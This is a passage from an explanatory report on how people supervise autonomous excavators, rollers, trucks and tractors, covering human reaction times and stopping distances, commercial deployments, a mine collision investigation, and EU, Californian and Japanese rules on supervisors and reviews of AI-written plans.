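Another CANOPIES group let people change a running plan or take over the controls. Deka, Phodapol and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Precision Agriculture Through Human-in-the-Loop Planning and Control*, took their system to a real vineyard, where two wheeled robots worked around a person. People can give a robot a new task from a prepared set or steer it with a joystick. The robot's movement combines its own command with the person's:

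u = u_r + k × u_h,

where u_r is the robot's command, u_h is the person's, and k is a number between 0 and 1. On open ground, k is close to 1 and the person can steer. It falls towards 0 as the robot approaches a state in which it would break a strict rule, such as a collision.

This stops a careless supervisor from driving into a vine, but it assumes the software's map is right. If a new ditch isn't on the map, a supervisor might try to steer around it through an area marked as forbidden. The joystick would then lose its effect, and the robot would follow its own command instead of stopping. A stop button should therefore bypass the formula. Deka and colleagues tested this shared steering only in a simulator.

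In the vineyard, a person walked towards one of the robots as it followed its route. The robot moved aside into a part of the field outside its plan, calculated a new route, and returned to its task when the person had moved away. Nobody reviewed the new route, which seems reasonable for a slow robot whose planner must obey fixed rules. Asking a supervisor each time someone walked past would be tedious. On a building site, a detour could take a truck over ground that nobody has checked, so it is better to require a new lease after every stop, as the excavator software does.

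### How far a machine travels before a person stops it

The distance a machine covers between the appearance of a hazard and a complete stop is

D = v(t₁ + t₂ + t₃) + b,

where v is its speed, t₁ is the time the supervisor takes to notice, t₂ the time to decide, t₃ the signal delay and b the braking distance. John Deere's autonomous tractor makes a useful example. Mobility Engineering Technology's *CES 2025* gives its top speed as 19 km/h and says that it can see about 25 metres ahead. The cameras are there so that the tractor can stop by itself, but it is worth asking whether a remote supervisor could do the job instead.

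*Quantifying the Remote Driver's Interaction with 5G-Enabled Level 4 Automated Vehicles* (2024) reports how quickly remote drivers responded to help requests from a 40-tonne automated truck. When they were watching the truck, they first responded after 2.9 seconds and reached a decision after 6.1 seconds. When they were reading on a tablet, these times rose to 8.2 and 10.3 seconds. The time between first response and decision was 3.2 seconds when they were watching and 2.1 seconds when they were reading.

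For the signal, *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) measured about 0.2 seconds for video to reach the operator over 5G and 0.3 seconds for a steering command to take effect, or 0.5 seconds in all. A brake command may differ somewhat. The braking distance comes from a limit for heavy tractors with hot brakes in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/68* (2015):

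b = 0.15v + 1.33v²/115,

with v in km/h and b in metres. At 19 km/h, this gives 7.0 metres. The table also includes Deere's orchard tractor, which sprays at 4 km/h.

| Stage | 19 km/h, watching | 19 km/h, reading | 4 km/h, watching | 4 km/h, reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 15.3 m | 43.3 m | 3.2 m | 9.1 m |
| Deciding | 16.9 m | 11.1 m | 3.6 m | 2.3 m |
| Signal delay | 2.6 m | 2.6 m | 0.6 m | 0.6 m |
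| Braking | 7.0 m | 7.0 m | 0.8 m | 0.8 m |
| Total | about 42 m | about 64 m | about 8 m | about 13 m |

At full speed, even an attentive supervisor would stop the tractor about 17 metres past an obstacle that came into its view at 25 metres. After braking and signal delay, the supervisor would have 2.9 seconds to respond, and the truck drivers needed all of that time. The orchard tractor would stop in time in both cases.

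A faster network would help very little, because signal delay accounts for less than three of the 42 metres. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), which measured a similar video delay, concluded that remote driving can be safe below 20 km/h. That conclusion applies to someone who is already driving, whereas a supervisor of an automatic machine has to work out what is happening before taking control.

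The human times are averages, so many responses would be slower. The truck also signalled that it needed help, while a supervisor may have to spot a hazard without any prompt. But deciding whether a truck should proceed is harder than pressing a stop button. The supervisors in Ezeagba's sprayer simulation took about 2.5 seconds to acknowledge a light combined with a vibration. If that acknowledgement had stopped the tractor, the tractor would have travelled about 23 metres, just within its range of vision. Stopping at every alert and assessing the situation afterwards might therefore work, but it would cause more needless stops and leave almost no margin for mud or a slow satellite link.

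Some supervisors instead wait before intervening. A participant in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) waited 10 to 20 seconds before helping a robot that was stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself. That is sensible for a stuck robot, but waiting is riskier with a moving tractor, which at full speed covers 53 metres in 10 seconds.

Better cameras haven't given supervisors much more time either. According to Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Unveils New Autonomous Machines*, the tractor's range of vision grew from 16 to 24 metres between generations, and its speed rose by 40%. At top speed, the time between seeing an obstacle and reaching it therefore grew only from about 4.2 to 4.5 seconds.

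### What a supervisor can stop in time

On-the-loop control suits hazards that develop over tens of seconds and are visible on the supervisor's screen, such as a truck heading to the wrong tip, if the screen shows its destination. A supervisor can also limit damage that builds up gradually. For example, someone who notices after a few metres that a sprayer is treating the wrong row can stop it before it treats the rest.

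The closed dumping area is a borderline case. Assuming the truck drivers' reaction times and the same signal delay, an attentive supervisor would need 6.6 seconds to see a worker enter the area and withdraw permission. Dumping began 11.3 seconds after dispatch, so the supervisor could prevent it if the worker appeared within 4.7 seconds of dispatch. A supervisor who was reading would need 10.8 seconds, so the worker would have to appear within the first half second.

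No supervisor could stop a tractor at full speed in time to avoid hitting a person who steps out five metres in front of it. The tractor would reach the person in about a second, and it would need seven metres to stop even if the brakes were applied instantly. Sensors on the machine can remove the human delay but can't shorten the braking distance, so only barriers, separate routes or a lower speed can prevent this kind of collision.

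Other hazards give no warning that a supervisor could act on. An excavator about to cut a buried cable looks just like one that is digging safely, so the check has to come before dispatch. Most steps missing from a plan also have to be caught before dispatch, for the same reason. During a network outage, the machine has to stop by itself.

Supervisors can gain time by setting a speed limit before the shift. By the same calculation, an attentive supervisor could stop the tractor within 25 metres at speeds up to just under 12 km/h, and one who is also doing something else could do so at up to just under 8 km/h. Both limits should be lower to allow for people who react more slowly than average.

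## How working sites and farms supervise autonomous machines

Those stopping distances are for a supervisor who is either watching the machine or reading on a tablet, but on some building sites in 2025 and 2026 the supervisor was driving a bulldozer. Commercial machines also differ from the research systems in who writes the plan, because a person usually decides what the job is and software works out the movements. Most companies that sell these machines don't say that a language model does any of the planning.

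### Excavators with an empty cab

Bedrock Robotics, a San Francisco company led by former engineers of the self-driving car firm Waymo, began paid excavation work with nobody in the cab in mid-August 2026. *Bedrock Robotics' first operator-free excavator deployments take off* (Oitzman, 2026) lists three projects, including a water treatment plant in Nevada and a large earthmoving job in Texas. The excavators clear ground and make rough cuts before more detailed work starts.

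A site manager sets the initial plan, including where to dig. A machine-learning model, trained on tens of thousands of hours of fieldwork, then interprets the surroundings and plans the excavator's movements. The manager writes the plan rather than reviewing it, and if the manager marks the wrong area, the model has no basis for detecting the error. Any second check has to come from the contractor's own procedures.

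The excavator's software monitors the machine's progress and contacts Bedrock if it gets stuck. Bedrock calls this having a "person in the loop". By Baum and Laux's definition, the person is on the loop while the digging goes well, because the excavator continues by default, and in the loop only when it is stuck and can't continue without help.

Monitoring progress is a good way to find a machine that has stalled, but it won't reveal that an excavator is digging quickly in the wrong place. Remote staff who wait for a call will miss that fault unless they also compare the hole with the drawings.

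According to Move the Needle's *Bedrock Robotics raises $600 million as autonomous excavators enter paid service* (2026), Bedrock says its machines can work among other equipment without physical barriers and stop if a person or "unauthorised object" gets too close. The Rundown's *Bedrock's autonomous excavators target construction's operator shortage* adds that the excavator restarts by itself once the area is clear. Nobody has to approve the stop or the restart, so both depend on the sensors. If a worker moved out of the sensors' view without leaving the area, the excavator might treat the area as clear. Someone also has to decide which objects are authorised, since a truck must come close to be loaded, and a mistake in that setting would be as serious as a mistake in the plan.

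Bedrock's supervision of its excavators changed quickly. In late 2025, they worked under human supervision for the contractor Sundt at a factory site in the American Southwest, loading trucks driven by people. ENR's *Bedrock Robotics Excavators Remove 65,000 Cubic Yards of Dirt on Southwest Project* puts the whole job at about 700,000 cubic yards, so the autonomous excavators had moved roughly 9% of it. Bedrock's chief executive, Boris Sofman, said then that geofencing kept the machine within a set area, away from people. In early 2026, the system still needed a human supervisor and the company was validating its collision avoidance, its chief technology officer said in Association for Advancing Automation's *Bedrock Robotics Excavator*, but about six months later there was no one in the cab.

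Geofencing protects people who stay outside the fence, but a machine that works without barriers must detect people to protect them, so its sensors' detection rate is the most important safety figure. The Rundown points out that evidence on detection and stopping behaviour over time is still needed to show how effective an automatic stop is.

Bedrock also told Fox News that remote human intervention is rare, but The Rundown notes that nobody has independently established this. Even if the claim is accurate, it is hard to interpret. If remote staff step in once every 100 hours, the excavator may have had one problem in that time and reported it, or it may have had ten and reported only one. A low intervention rate is good news only if a separate check, such as a later survey of the ground, confirms that the work was right.

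### One operator and three rollers

A roller's job is simpler than an excavator's. It compacts soil by driving back and forth over an area, so its plan consists of a boundary, a number of passes and a few settings. Raczon (2026) reported in *Autonomous Equipment Creeps Even Closer to Conventional Jobsites* that in September 2026 one operator was overseeing three rollers compacting ground for a new runway in Puerto Rico.

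People usually give rollers their plans directly. With Caterpillar's system, the operator records the boundary by driving the machine along the edge of the area, or loads a saved one, and then uses three inputs to set how the roller should compact the area. With a kit from Bluelight Machines, the operator draws the area on a phone or tablet and presses "Go". Equipment World's *Bluelight Machines Brings Affordable Autonomy to Construction* quotes the company's chief executive, Dick Zhang, as saying a new user can learn this in about three minutes. Bluelight's newer kit for asphalt rollers, which Equipment World covered in November 2026, also follows patterns the operator sets.

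Neither method needs a language model. Driving the boundary is safer because it records only positions the machine has reached, so the boundary can't extend past the end of the field, unlike the farmer's 300-foot row. A shape drawn with a finger can be a few metres out. A saved boundary can also go out of date, like the foreman's nine o'clock approval.

The person who draws the work area often watches the roller from the cab of another machine. Zhang describes a bulldozer driver doing useful work while "babysitting the autonomous roller". Bluelight's common pairings are a foreman with a roller, a bulldozer driver with a compactor, and the driver of a leading truck with an automatic truck behind. Zhang says one contractor's idle time fell from 70% to 6% after it installed the system.

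However, people in the engine gauge experiment overlooked many of the automation's misses when they had other work to do, as the bulldozer driver always does. Being on the site may make up for some of the lost attention, because the driver can see the ground and hear someone shout, but nobody has published a measurement of how much.

### Trucks, dams and the usual ratio

In another arrangement, a remote supervisor still does the hardest driving. Operator Max Bogacz ran three dump trucks in Naples, Florida, from a command centre 40 miles away in Fort Myers, using Teleo's system. The trucks drove between points by themselves, and Bogacz took over to pull up beside the excavator or dump a load, according to Equipment World's *World's First Operator to Run Multiple Driverless Dump Trucks at Once*.

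It makes sense to have a person drive during loading and dumping, because they can wait for the excavator's bucket to clear the truck even if the plan has no flag for it. But the driving limits how many trucks one person can manage. If loading and dumping take five minutes of a 15-minute round trip, one operator can handle at most three trucks, and only if they arrive at evenly spaced times. The 12 trucks the contractor planned to equip would therefore need four operators.

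At the Naruse Dam in northern Japan, the contractor Kajima has planned the whole site around automatic machines. Three or four people in a control room have run up to 14 dump trucks, bulldozers and rollers at once. The machines carry material to the dam, spread it and compact it in layers. Engineers work out the sequence beforehand with scheduling software, and the control room staff send instructions and watch for trouble. Kajima first used the system, called A4CSEL, on a dam in 2015, long before anyone used an LLM to write plans for machines.

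Naruse has between 3.5 and 4.7 machines per person, compared with three in Puerto Rico and Florida. TerraFirma, an American start-up that raised $115 million in 2026 to build semi-automatic earthmoving equipment, promises a similar gain. Equipment World reported the company's claim that operators overseeing machines from screens could be up to 300% more effective, which taken literally means up to four times the output.

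These ratios are far below the 15 machines per supervisor that the capacity formula allowed for one short review per plan, partly because these supervisors also drive or do other work. Companies may also be keeping some of their supervisors' attention in reserve. Three or four machines per person is therefore a better starting assumption for a site manager than 15. But that figure comes from a handful of well-publicised projects, most of them with repetitive work, and companies would be less likely to announce the ratio for a failing project.

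### Remote staff who clear a tractor's stops

Farm machines pose a different supervision problem because a tractor may work all night with nobody nearby. John Deere's autonomous tractor follows a route that software calculates from the field boundary and the width of the implement. The farmer brings the tractor to the field, starts it from a phone and can check on it remotely. If the cameras pick up something the software can't classify as harmless, the tractor stops and a person looks at the pictures to decide whether it can continue.

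Carbon Robotics, a Seattle company known for its laser-weeding robots, introduced a kit in 2025 that lets an existing Deere tractor drive itself. The company's staff watch the tractors from a remote centre and can take control when one stops. The farmer still decides which field to work and what to do there.

The tractor stops before alerting the supervisor, who therefore doesn't need to respond within 2.9 seconds when the cameras detect an obstacle. A slow answer only delays the work. But as in Li and colleagues' robot teams, the software calls the supervisor only when it detects something. If the cameras miss a ditch, the tractor doesn't stop and no one receives a picture.

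Remote staff can also answer only some kinds of questions. They can tell a tumbleweed from a calf as well as the farmer can, but they probably don't know that the farmer sold the far strip last year or that the wet corner won't carry the tractor's weight in April. The farmer knows these things but may be asleep or busy with other work, since the machine was bought to free up time. A tractor with the wrong field boundary could therefore work until morning without an attentive remote operator noticing anything unusual.

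| System | Where the plan comes from | Where the supervisor is | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock excavators | A site manager, with a model planning the movements | Remote | Helps when the excavator is stuck |
| Bluelight rollers | A person who draws the area on a phone or tablet | Often in another machine's cab | Watches while doing other work |
| Teleo trucks | A repeated run between points | A command centre 40 miles away | Drives during loading and dumping |
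| Kajima's machines at Naruse | Engineers using scheduling software | A control room | Sends instructions and monitors the machines |
| John Deere tractor | The farmer, with software calculating the route | Elsewhere, with a phone or screen | Decides whether a stopped tractor can continue |
| Carbon Robotics tractor kit | The farmer | A remote centre | Resolves stops and can take control |

Supervisors in all six systems mainly handle exceptions or share the driving. None of the systems has a routine step for reading an AI-written plan, because people or conventional software set the job. Every supervisor can do more than press a stop button, though a bulldozer driver glancing at a roller may have time for little else.

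### When the author of the plan becomes its reader

This division of work may not last. Peterson, Bedrock's chief technology officer, told Oitzman that the company wants an excavator, a bulldozer, a truck and perhaps a grader to work together. CapitalG, one of its investors, describes a future in which a contractor specifies an outcome, such as a site ready for foundations, and the system coordinates the machines to deliver it. Komatsu and AIM Intelligent Machines announced a partnership in August 2026 that they say will let bulldozers and excavators plan earthmoving tasks as well as carry them out.

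A system that turns "prepare this site for a foundation" into jobs for four machines is a full AI planner, whether or not it uses a language model. The site manager, who now writes the plan, would review the system's plan instead. This may be harder than writing one, because a missing step or wait is difficult to notice in a finished plan.

The change would also weaken any comparison with present machines. If a company reports few interventions over thousands of hours, those hours come from jobs that people planned, mostly one machine at a time. They are useful evidence that the machine can dig, haul or compact as instructed, but they don't show how often a planner would give several machines bad instructions, or how often a manager would notice. A contractor that switches from human planning to an AI planner should count its trial hours from zero, much as Bedrock spent a year under human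 supervision before it took the operator out of the cab.

### Sixty thousand stops and no injuries

Bluelight has published more figures than most companies. By March 2026, its customers had automatically compacted over a billion square feet of ground with no recorded injuries. *Bluelight Expands Retrofit Autonomy to Volvo Articulated Trucks, Cat Rollers* (Waldschmidt, 2026) also gives the company's counts of more than 300,000 detected objects and 60,000 automatic safety stops. About one detection in five led to a stop, or roughly one stop per 17,000 square feet.

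A rough conversion gives an estimate of the supervisor's workload. In 2025 Bluelight reported about 500 million square feet and 10,000 miles of automatic driving. If that ratio held, a billion square feet would correspond to 20,000 miles, or three stops per mile. A roller moving at three miles an hour would stop nine times an hour, and three rollers would stop 27 times. If a person had to look at each stop for 30 seconds before the roller could move again, these checks would take 13.5 minutes of every hour.

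Bedrock's excavators restart by themselves, which is understandable because a foreman who had to clear 27 stops an hour, most of them for nothing dangerous, would soon press the button without looking. As a compromise, the machine could restart by itself after stopping for a traffic cone but need someone's permission after stopping for a person. This would work only if the software could reliably tell cones from people.

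Bluelight's total includes stops for workers and trucks, but also for cones and the wooden stakes that mark ground levels. It doesn't separate stops that may have prevented an injury from those that only prevented damage to a stake. The machine made all of these stops itself, so the total can't be used to estimate how often human supervisors intervened or what they noticed.

Zero injuries is encouraging but statistically weak evidence. When an event hasn't happened in a given amount of work, the true rate could still be as high as about three events in that amount, with 95% confidence. At three miles an hour, 20,000 miles is roughly 6,700 hours, so the record is compatible with anything from no injuries to nearly one a year for each roller in full-time use, which would be appalling. The real rate is probably much lower, since rollers are slow and easy to hear. But demonstrating that from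 injuries alone would take many times more hours, and the count depends on customers reporting injuries to the company.

There is no count of how many times a person came too close and the roller failed to stop. Companies could estimate it from the machines' camera footage without waiting for an accident. A reviewer would pick hours of footage at random, mark every moment when a person came within a set distance, and check whether the machine had stopped. If it had stopped in all of 300 such encounters, the miss rate would probably be below 1%. Reviewing only the footage of stops would be quicker, but would leave out the cases where the machine failed to stop.

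The same method could measure human supervision. A contractor could keep the footage and the tablet's log, have an independent reviewer mark the moments when a careful supervisor should have stepped in, and compare them with the moments when the supervisor did. Bedrock's customers could do something similar for the plan by comparing each day's survey with the drawings. The Rundown suggests other figures useful to contractors, including near misses, the length of each intervention and the number of machines per support worker.

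### A road on a mine's map

Mines have used autonomous haul trucks since 2008, longer than building sites have used anything similar, and mine regulators investigate serious accidents. Each truck follows roads stored in a central control system. Mine staff draw those roads, assign them to trucks, and often have to change them because the pit changes. Vehicles with human drivers share some of the roads and carry a screen that shows where the autonomous trucks are.

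In August 2014, an autonomous truck at a mine in Western Australia turned at an intersection into the path of a water cart, a vehicle that sprays roads to keep dust down. The water cart's driver tried to avoid the truck, but the two collided. The causes listed in the state mines regulator's significant incident report, *Collision between an autonomous haul truck and manned water cart*, included the driver not knowing which way the truck would turn and the mine's inadequate procedures for managing changes when staff planned and assigned roads in the control system.

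The truck was following its assigned path. People had put the road into the system and the system had accepted it, but the driver who most needed to know about it was unaware of it. A stop button would have helped only in the last moments. If someone had checked at the time of the change which other vehicles used that intersection, the mine could have prevented the conflict and would have had a chance to warn the drivers.

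An investigation like this can explain how an approval failed in real traffic, under a rare combination of events that few simulations would include. A company's own summary is seldom this detailed. But investigations begin after something has gone wrong, so their reports leave out the bad road assignments that staff caught in time and those that happened to do no harm. If a water cart were near an intersection on 2% of a truck's passes, the truck could make a badly planned turn there an average of 50 times before the two vehicles met. A mine that wants to find such faults earlier has to check its map against the ground and the traffic regularly, even when nothing has gone wrong.

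## What laws and safety standards require of the supervisor

The main rules in Europe, California and Japan cover where the supervisor of a driverless machine must be and whether that person can stop it. None requires anyone to read an AI-written plan before the machine starts.

### Europe's supervisor can stop, start and move a machine

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, manufacturers follow a 2006 directive that includes the role of driver but not that of supervisor. The new regulation defines a supervisor as the person responsible for overseeing "autonomous mobile machinery", which means machines that can operate safely in their working area without an operator's constant attention.

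Where relevant, such a machine must have a "supervisory function", which is a remote link with four main features:

- It gives the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, and an alert when something dangerous happens or is about to.
- The supervisor can use it to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, and for nothing else.
- These commands work only when the supervisor can see the machine and its working area, directly or on a screen, and the protective devices are working.
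- The machine can't operate when the function is inactive.

The machine must also work in a guarded enclosure or detect people, animals and obstacles, or both if the risk calls for it.

These are design requirements, so they bind the manufacturer, not the contractor. They don't limit how many machines one person can supervise. They also allow surveillance to be "non permanent", so the supervisor may look away between alerts. In Baum and Laux's terms, this supervisor is on the loop.

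The short list of commands may not cover the instructions a supervisor gives an AI planner. In the puddle test, while the truck was driving, the operator typed an instruction to avoid the water. That instruction is neither a stop nor a start, and only arguably a move to safety, so a manufacturer might have to offer it through a separate planning screen. The provisions on autonomous machines don't specify what such a screen must show.

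Read literally, the third feature disables the remote stop when the camera fails, which is when a supervisor may most want it. The fourth may solve this problem if losing the picture deactivates the whole function and so halts the machine.

These requirements do not apply to farm tractors covered by the EU's separate tractor regulation, but they do apply to machinery mounted on those tractors. A purpose-built orchard robot may therefore need a supervisory function while a driverless tractor in the same orchard does not.

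### Whether the AI Act reaches an excavator

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to plan review. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or override its output, and stop the system. A plan is an output, so a foreman who can reject it has the power that Article 14 describes, but having that power doesn't oblige the foreman to read the plan.

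Under current law, Article 14 of the AI Act does not and will not apply directly to machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery out of the group of products that must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. The European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For up to a year and a half, new machines could therefore need a supervisory function but not the wider oversight features of Article 14. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, cautions in its summary *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. For tractors, the AI Act only requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account in future tractor rules, with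 no deadline.

The Commission's list includes human oversight, record-keeping and the reporting of serious incidents. It omits Article 26, which requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Machines could therefore have good oversight features while the organisations using them have no matching duty to train the people who oversee them.

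It is also unclear whether a planner would count as high-risk. To qualify, it must be a product or safety component that needs assessment by an outside body. Under the amended definition, a component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks, and the European Union's explanatory text excludes AI intended solely for automation or better performance. A company that sells its planner as a way to move more soil could argue that the planner is excluded. However, the definition also includes components whose failure endangers people, and a planner that omits "excavator at rest" can endanger them. It therefore seems better to treat a planner that coordinates heavy machines as a safety component, but companies have an incentive to argue otherwise.

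Trade unionists Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani warn of this kind of gap in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (2026). They say a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude even AI-supported braking. Manufacturers may use the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani object that standards can't create protections the law doesn't guarantee.

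### California's operator at the controls

Section 3441(b) of California's safety orders requires that self-propelled farm equipment in motion "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls", as quoted in Precision Farming Dealer's *Monarch Tractor's Petition for Updated Autonomous Tractor Regulations Denied*. The rule dates from the 1970s, when the worry was that tractors would roll over or that workers would jump off moving ones. A narrow exception, described in Cal/OSHA Standards Board's *OSHSB Petition File No. 571 Board Staff Review* (2019), lets the operator be up to 10 feet from the controls if the machine travels at two miles an hour or less.

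Manufacturers have tried twice to change California's rule requiring a driver on tractors. The state's standards board turned down a request from an equipment makers' association in 2019. In December 2021, the tractor company Monarch asked the board to allow driverless tractors under certain conditions, arguing that the old wording was ambiguous. Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, considered the wording clear and thought it covered self-driving tractors too, according to the Cal/OSHA Standards Board's *Proposed Petition Decision*. The board rejected the petition four to three in June 2022.

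A later Cal/OSHA memo allows driverless tractors if no workers are in the danger zone, which in practice means empty fields. Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback* describes four options that the agency's staff then put to the board:

1. Allow only light, slow, low-powered machines in fields with people.
2. Require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing.
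3. Require state approval of each machine before commercial use, with prompt reports of accidents and near misses.
4. Make no new rule for now.

The board's chair said no decision would come soon. The operator rule was still in place in late August 2026, when *Safety standards could be preventing greater safety in Mendocino County's vineyards?* (Coryell, 2026) reported that the rule hindered autonomous machines that treat vine disease with ultraviolet lamps instead of sprays.

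An operator in the seat has advantages over a remote one because there is no signal delay and the brake is within reach. But someone who has never seen the mission file can satisfy the rule. All four options have the same gap. Even the third, the strictest, would have the state approve the machine once without reviewing the farmer's daily instructions.

### Japan separates watching from driving

Japan has guidance for automated construction but few binding duties specific to it. The Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism's *自動施工における安全ルール Ver.1.0* (2024) gives contractors safety rules for planning automated work, including the roles of the companies involved and how to assess risk. The ministry tried the rules on four real projects, including work at the Naruse Dam, and plans a second version, according to its progress paper *本年度の取り組みについて*. Contractors have been reluctant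 to use remote and automated machines because the country's workplace safety law doesn't specify duties or qualifications for such machines.

The labour ministry set up an expert panel in late 2025 to fill that gap. The panel's draft interim report of June 2026, *機械の無人運転における安全確保等に関する専門家検討会 中間とりまとめ（案）* (Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, 2026), describes the supervisor's job more precisely than any of the other rules. It isn't law, and the panel wants separate teams to work out the details for each type of machine.

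The panel separates autonomous operation, where the machine is normally in control, from remote operation, where a person is. In autonomous operation, the person only starts and restarts the machine, monitors it, and stops it in an emergency. One person may monitor several autonomous machines, with the number depending on the type and the risk, but may drive only one. A supervisor who takes over one machine must first hand the others to someone else or stop them safely.

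That last requirement would rule out some of the savings companies hope for. If one operator drives three trucks through loading and dumping, one after another with no gap, the site would need a second person to monitor the two trucks the operator isn't driving.

The draft also comes closer than the other rules to requiring a check before work. When planning a job, the employer must decide whether to use driverless machines, whether people will work among them, and where to put any machine-only zone. If the work, the location or the machines' position changes, the employer must check whether the zone still reduces the risk and revise it if necessary. This recheck would cover the trench someone digs after the foreman's nine o'clock approval, if the trench changes where people or machines go. It wouldn't cover a missing step in the plan, because the employer checks the boundary of the work,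 not its sequence.

Zones that exclude people are more practical at dam sites than on farms. The panel at Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare heard that farm machines work in such varied places that it is hard to keep people out. The agriculture ministry has had separate voluntary guidance for robot tractors since 2017, which originally assumed that the user would watch from in or beside the field.

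### Two design standards

ISO 17757, from the international standards body ISO, is a safety standard for autonomous and semi-autonomous machines used in earthmoving and mining. It also covers the hardware, software and infrastructure that run them, which would include the control system that stores the map of a mine's roads and probably a planner that assigns jobs to trucks. It covers remote control only when that is part of an autonomous system. ISO 18497 is the safety standard for farm machinery, from partly automated to fully autonomous. Since 2024 it has had four parts, on design principles, protection from obstacles, the zones where machines operate, and how to test that the safety measures work.

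Both are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract adopts them. According to Agri-Pulse, California's staff found no binding safety rules anywhere specifically for self-propelled autonomous farm equipment, and the state's Farm Bureau wants machines that meet international standards to be allowed into fields. Meeting those standards would be reasonable evidence that a tractor can detect a person and stop, but not that a given day's plan sends it to the right field.

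### The duties side by side

| Rule | Review of the plan before work | Watching during work | Remote stop | Permission to restart | Training of the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 | No duty, though the manufacturer's instructions must describe working areas and danger zones | Need not be constant, but the machine must send alerts | Required where a supervisory function is relevant | Supervisor can start the machine remotely, with no duty to approve each restart | Not in the provisions on autonomous machines |
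| AI Act, Article 14, not directly applicable to machinery | No duty, but the person must be able to reject an output | Person must be able to monitor the system | Person must be able to stop the system, not necessarily from a distance | Not specified | In Article 26, which is not on the Commission's list |
| California, section 3441(b) | No duty | Operator at the controls | Not specified | Not specified | Not in this provision |
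| Japan's draft report, not law | Employer sets any machine-only zone, with no duty to read the machine's plan | One person may monitor several machines | Emergency stop is part of the person's role | Restarting is part of the person's role | Driving skills listed for remote operation only |

Nothing in the first column requires anyone to review a plan between stages, whether a person or an AI wrote it. A site could comply with every row and still let an LLM drop a waiting condition when converting the action sequence into behaviour trees.

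General duties may apply to some plans indirectly. Under European Union rules, the movement of an autonomous machine must account for the risks of the area where it works, which surely include buried cables. But the manufacturer must meet this requirement through the machine's design, months or years before the planner writes "dig at point B". The contractor decides whether anyone checks point B against the cable map.

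### Should the law require someone to read the plan?

The first reason for a legal duty to check plans is that a stop button can't prevent some harms, such as a cut cable. Competition is another reason, because a contractor who spends two minutes checking every plan pays for idle machines and may lose the next job to a rival who checks none. A legal duty would put the same cost on both.

A duty could also produce records. California's committee found almost no injury data on autonomous tractors, partly because accident reports don't distinguish autonomous tractors from ordinary ones. Ståhl and Romani imagine a case in which a forklift's AI fails to brake for a worker and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. A log of each plan, change and approval would at least let an investigator find out whether the fault was visible before dispatch.

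The main argument against requiring this reading is that nobody has shown it would work. People in the errands experiment couldn't tell sound plans from faulty ones, and a foreman with forty approvals to sign may do no better. In that case, the law would add signatures without improving safety, and the signatures would make it easy to blame the foreman. Ståhl and Romani want responsibility to stay with those who design, manufacture and deploy the technology, but a duty on the individual reviewer would shift it away from them.

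Such a law would also be hard to word. "Between stages" has a clear meaning for a system that writes an action sequence and then behaviour trees, but a company could merge the two stages and leave no place for a gate. California's operator rule specified a seat because a person sitting there could prevent the accidents regulators knew about, and fifty years later it applies to machines that don't need one. A law that specified a human reader could become just as outdated if automatic checkers become much better than people.

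Enforcement would also require staff. Critics of California's third option doubt that the agency could approve hundreds of machines without long delays. No regulator could approve every plan, so inspectors would have to sample employers' records, as they do to enforce many other safety duties.

A narrower duty avoids most of these problems. The law could make the employer responsible for an independent check of any plan that includes digging near buried pipes or cables, lifting over people or another listed danger. The checker could be a person or a program, if it uses information the planner didn't supply, such as a current survey. The employer would keep the result and occasionally test the check with planted faults. Many building sites already require a permit before anyone digs, so this would extend a familiar practice to software-written plans.

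European countries may be able to require employers to check plans without waiting for the Commission. Article 5 of the Machinery Regulation lets them set their own rules to protect workers who use machines, as long as those rules don't allow changes to the machines that conflict with the regulation. These checks would still miss dangers that aren't on the list, and small farms would find the requirement hardest to meet, because the farmer who typed the request may be the only person available to check the plan.
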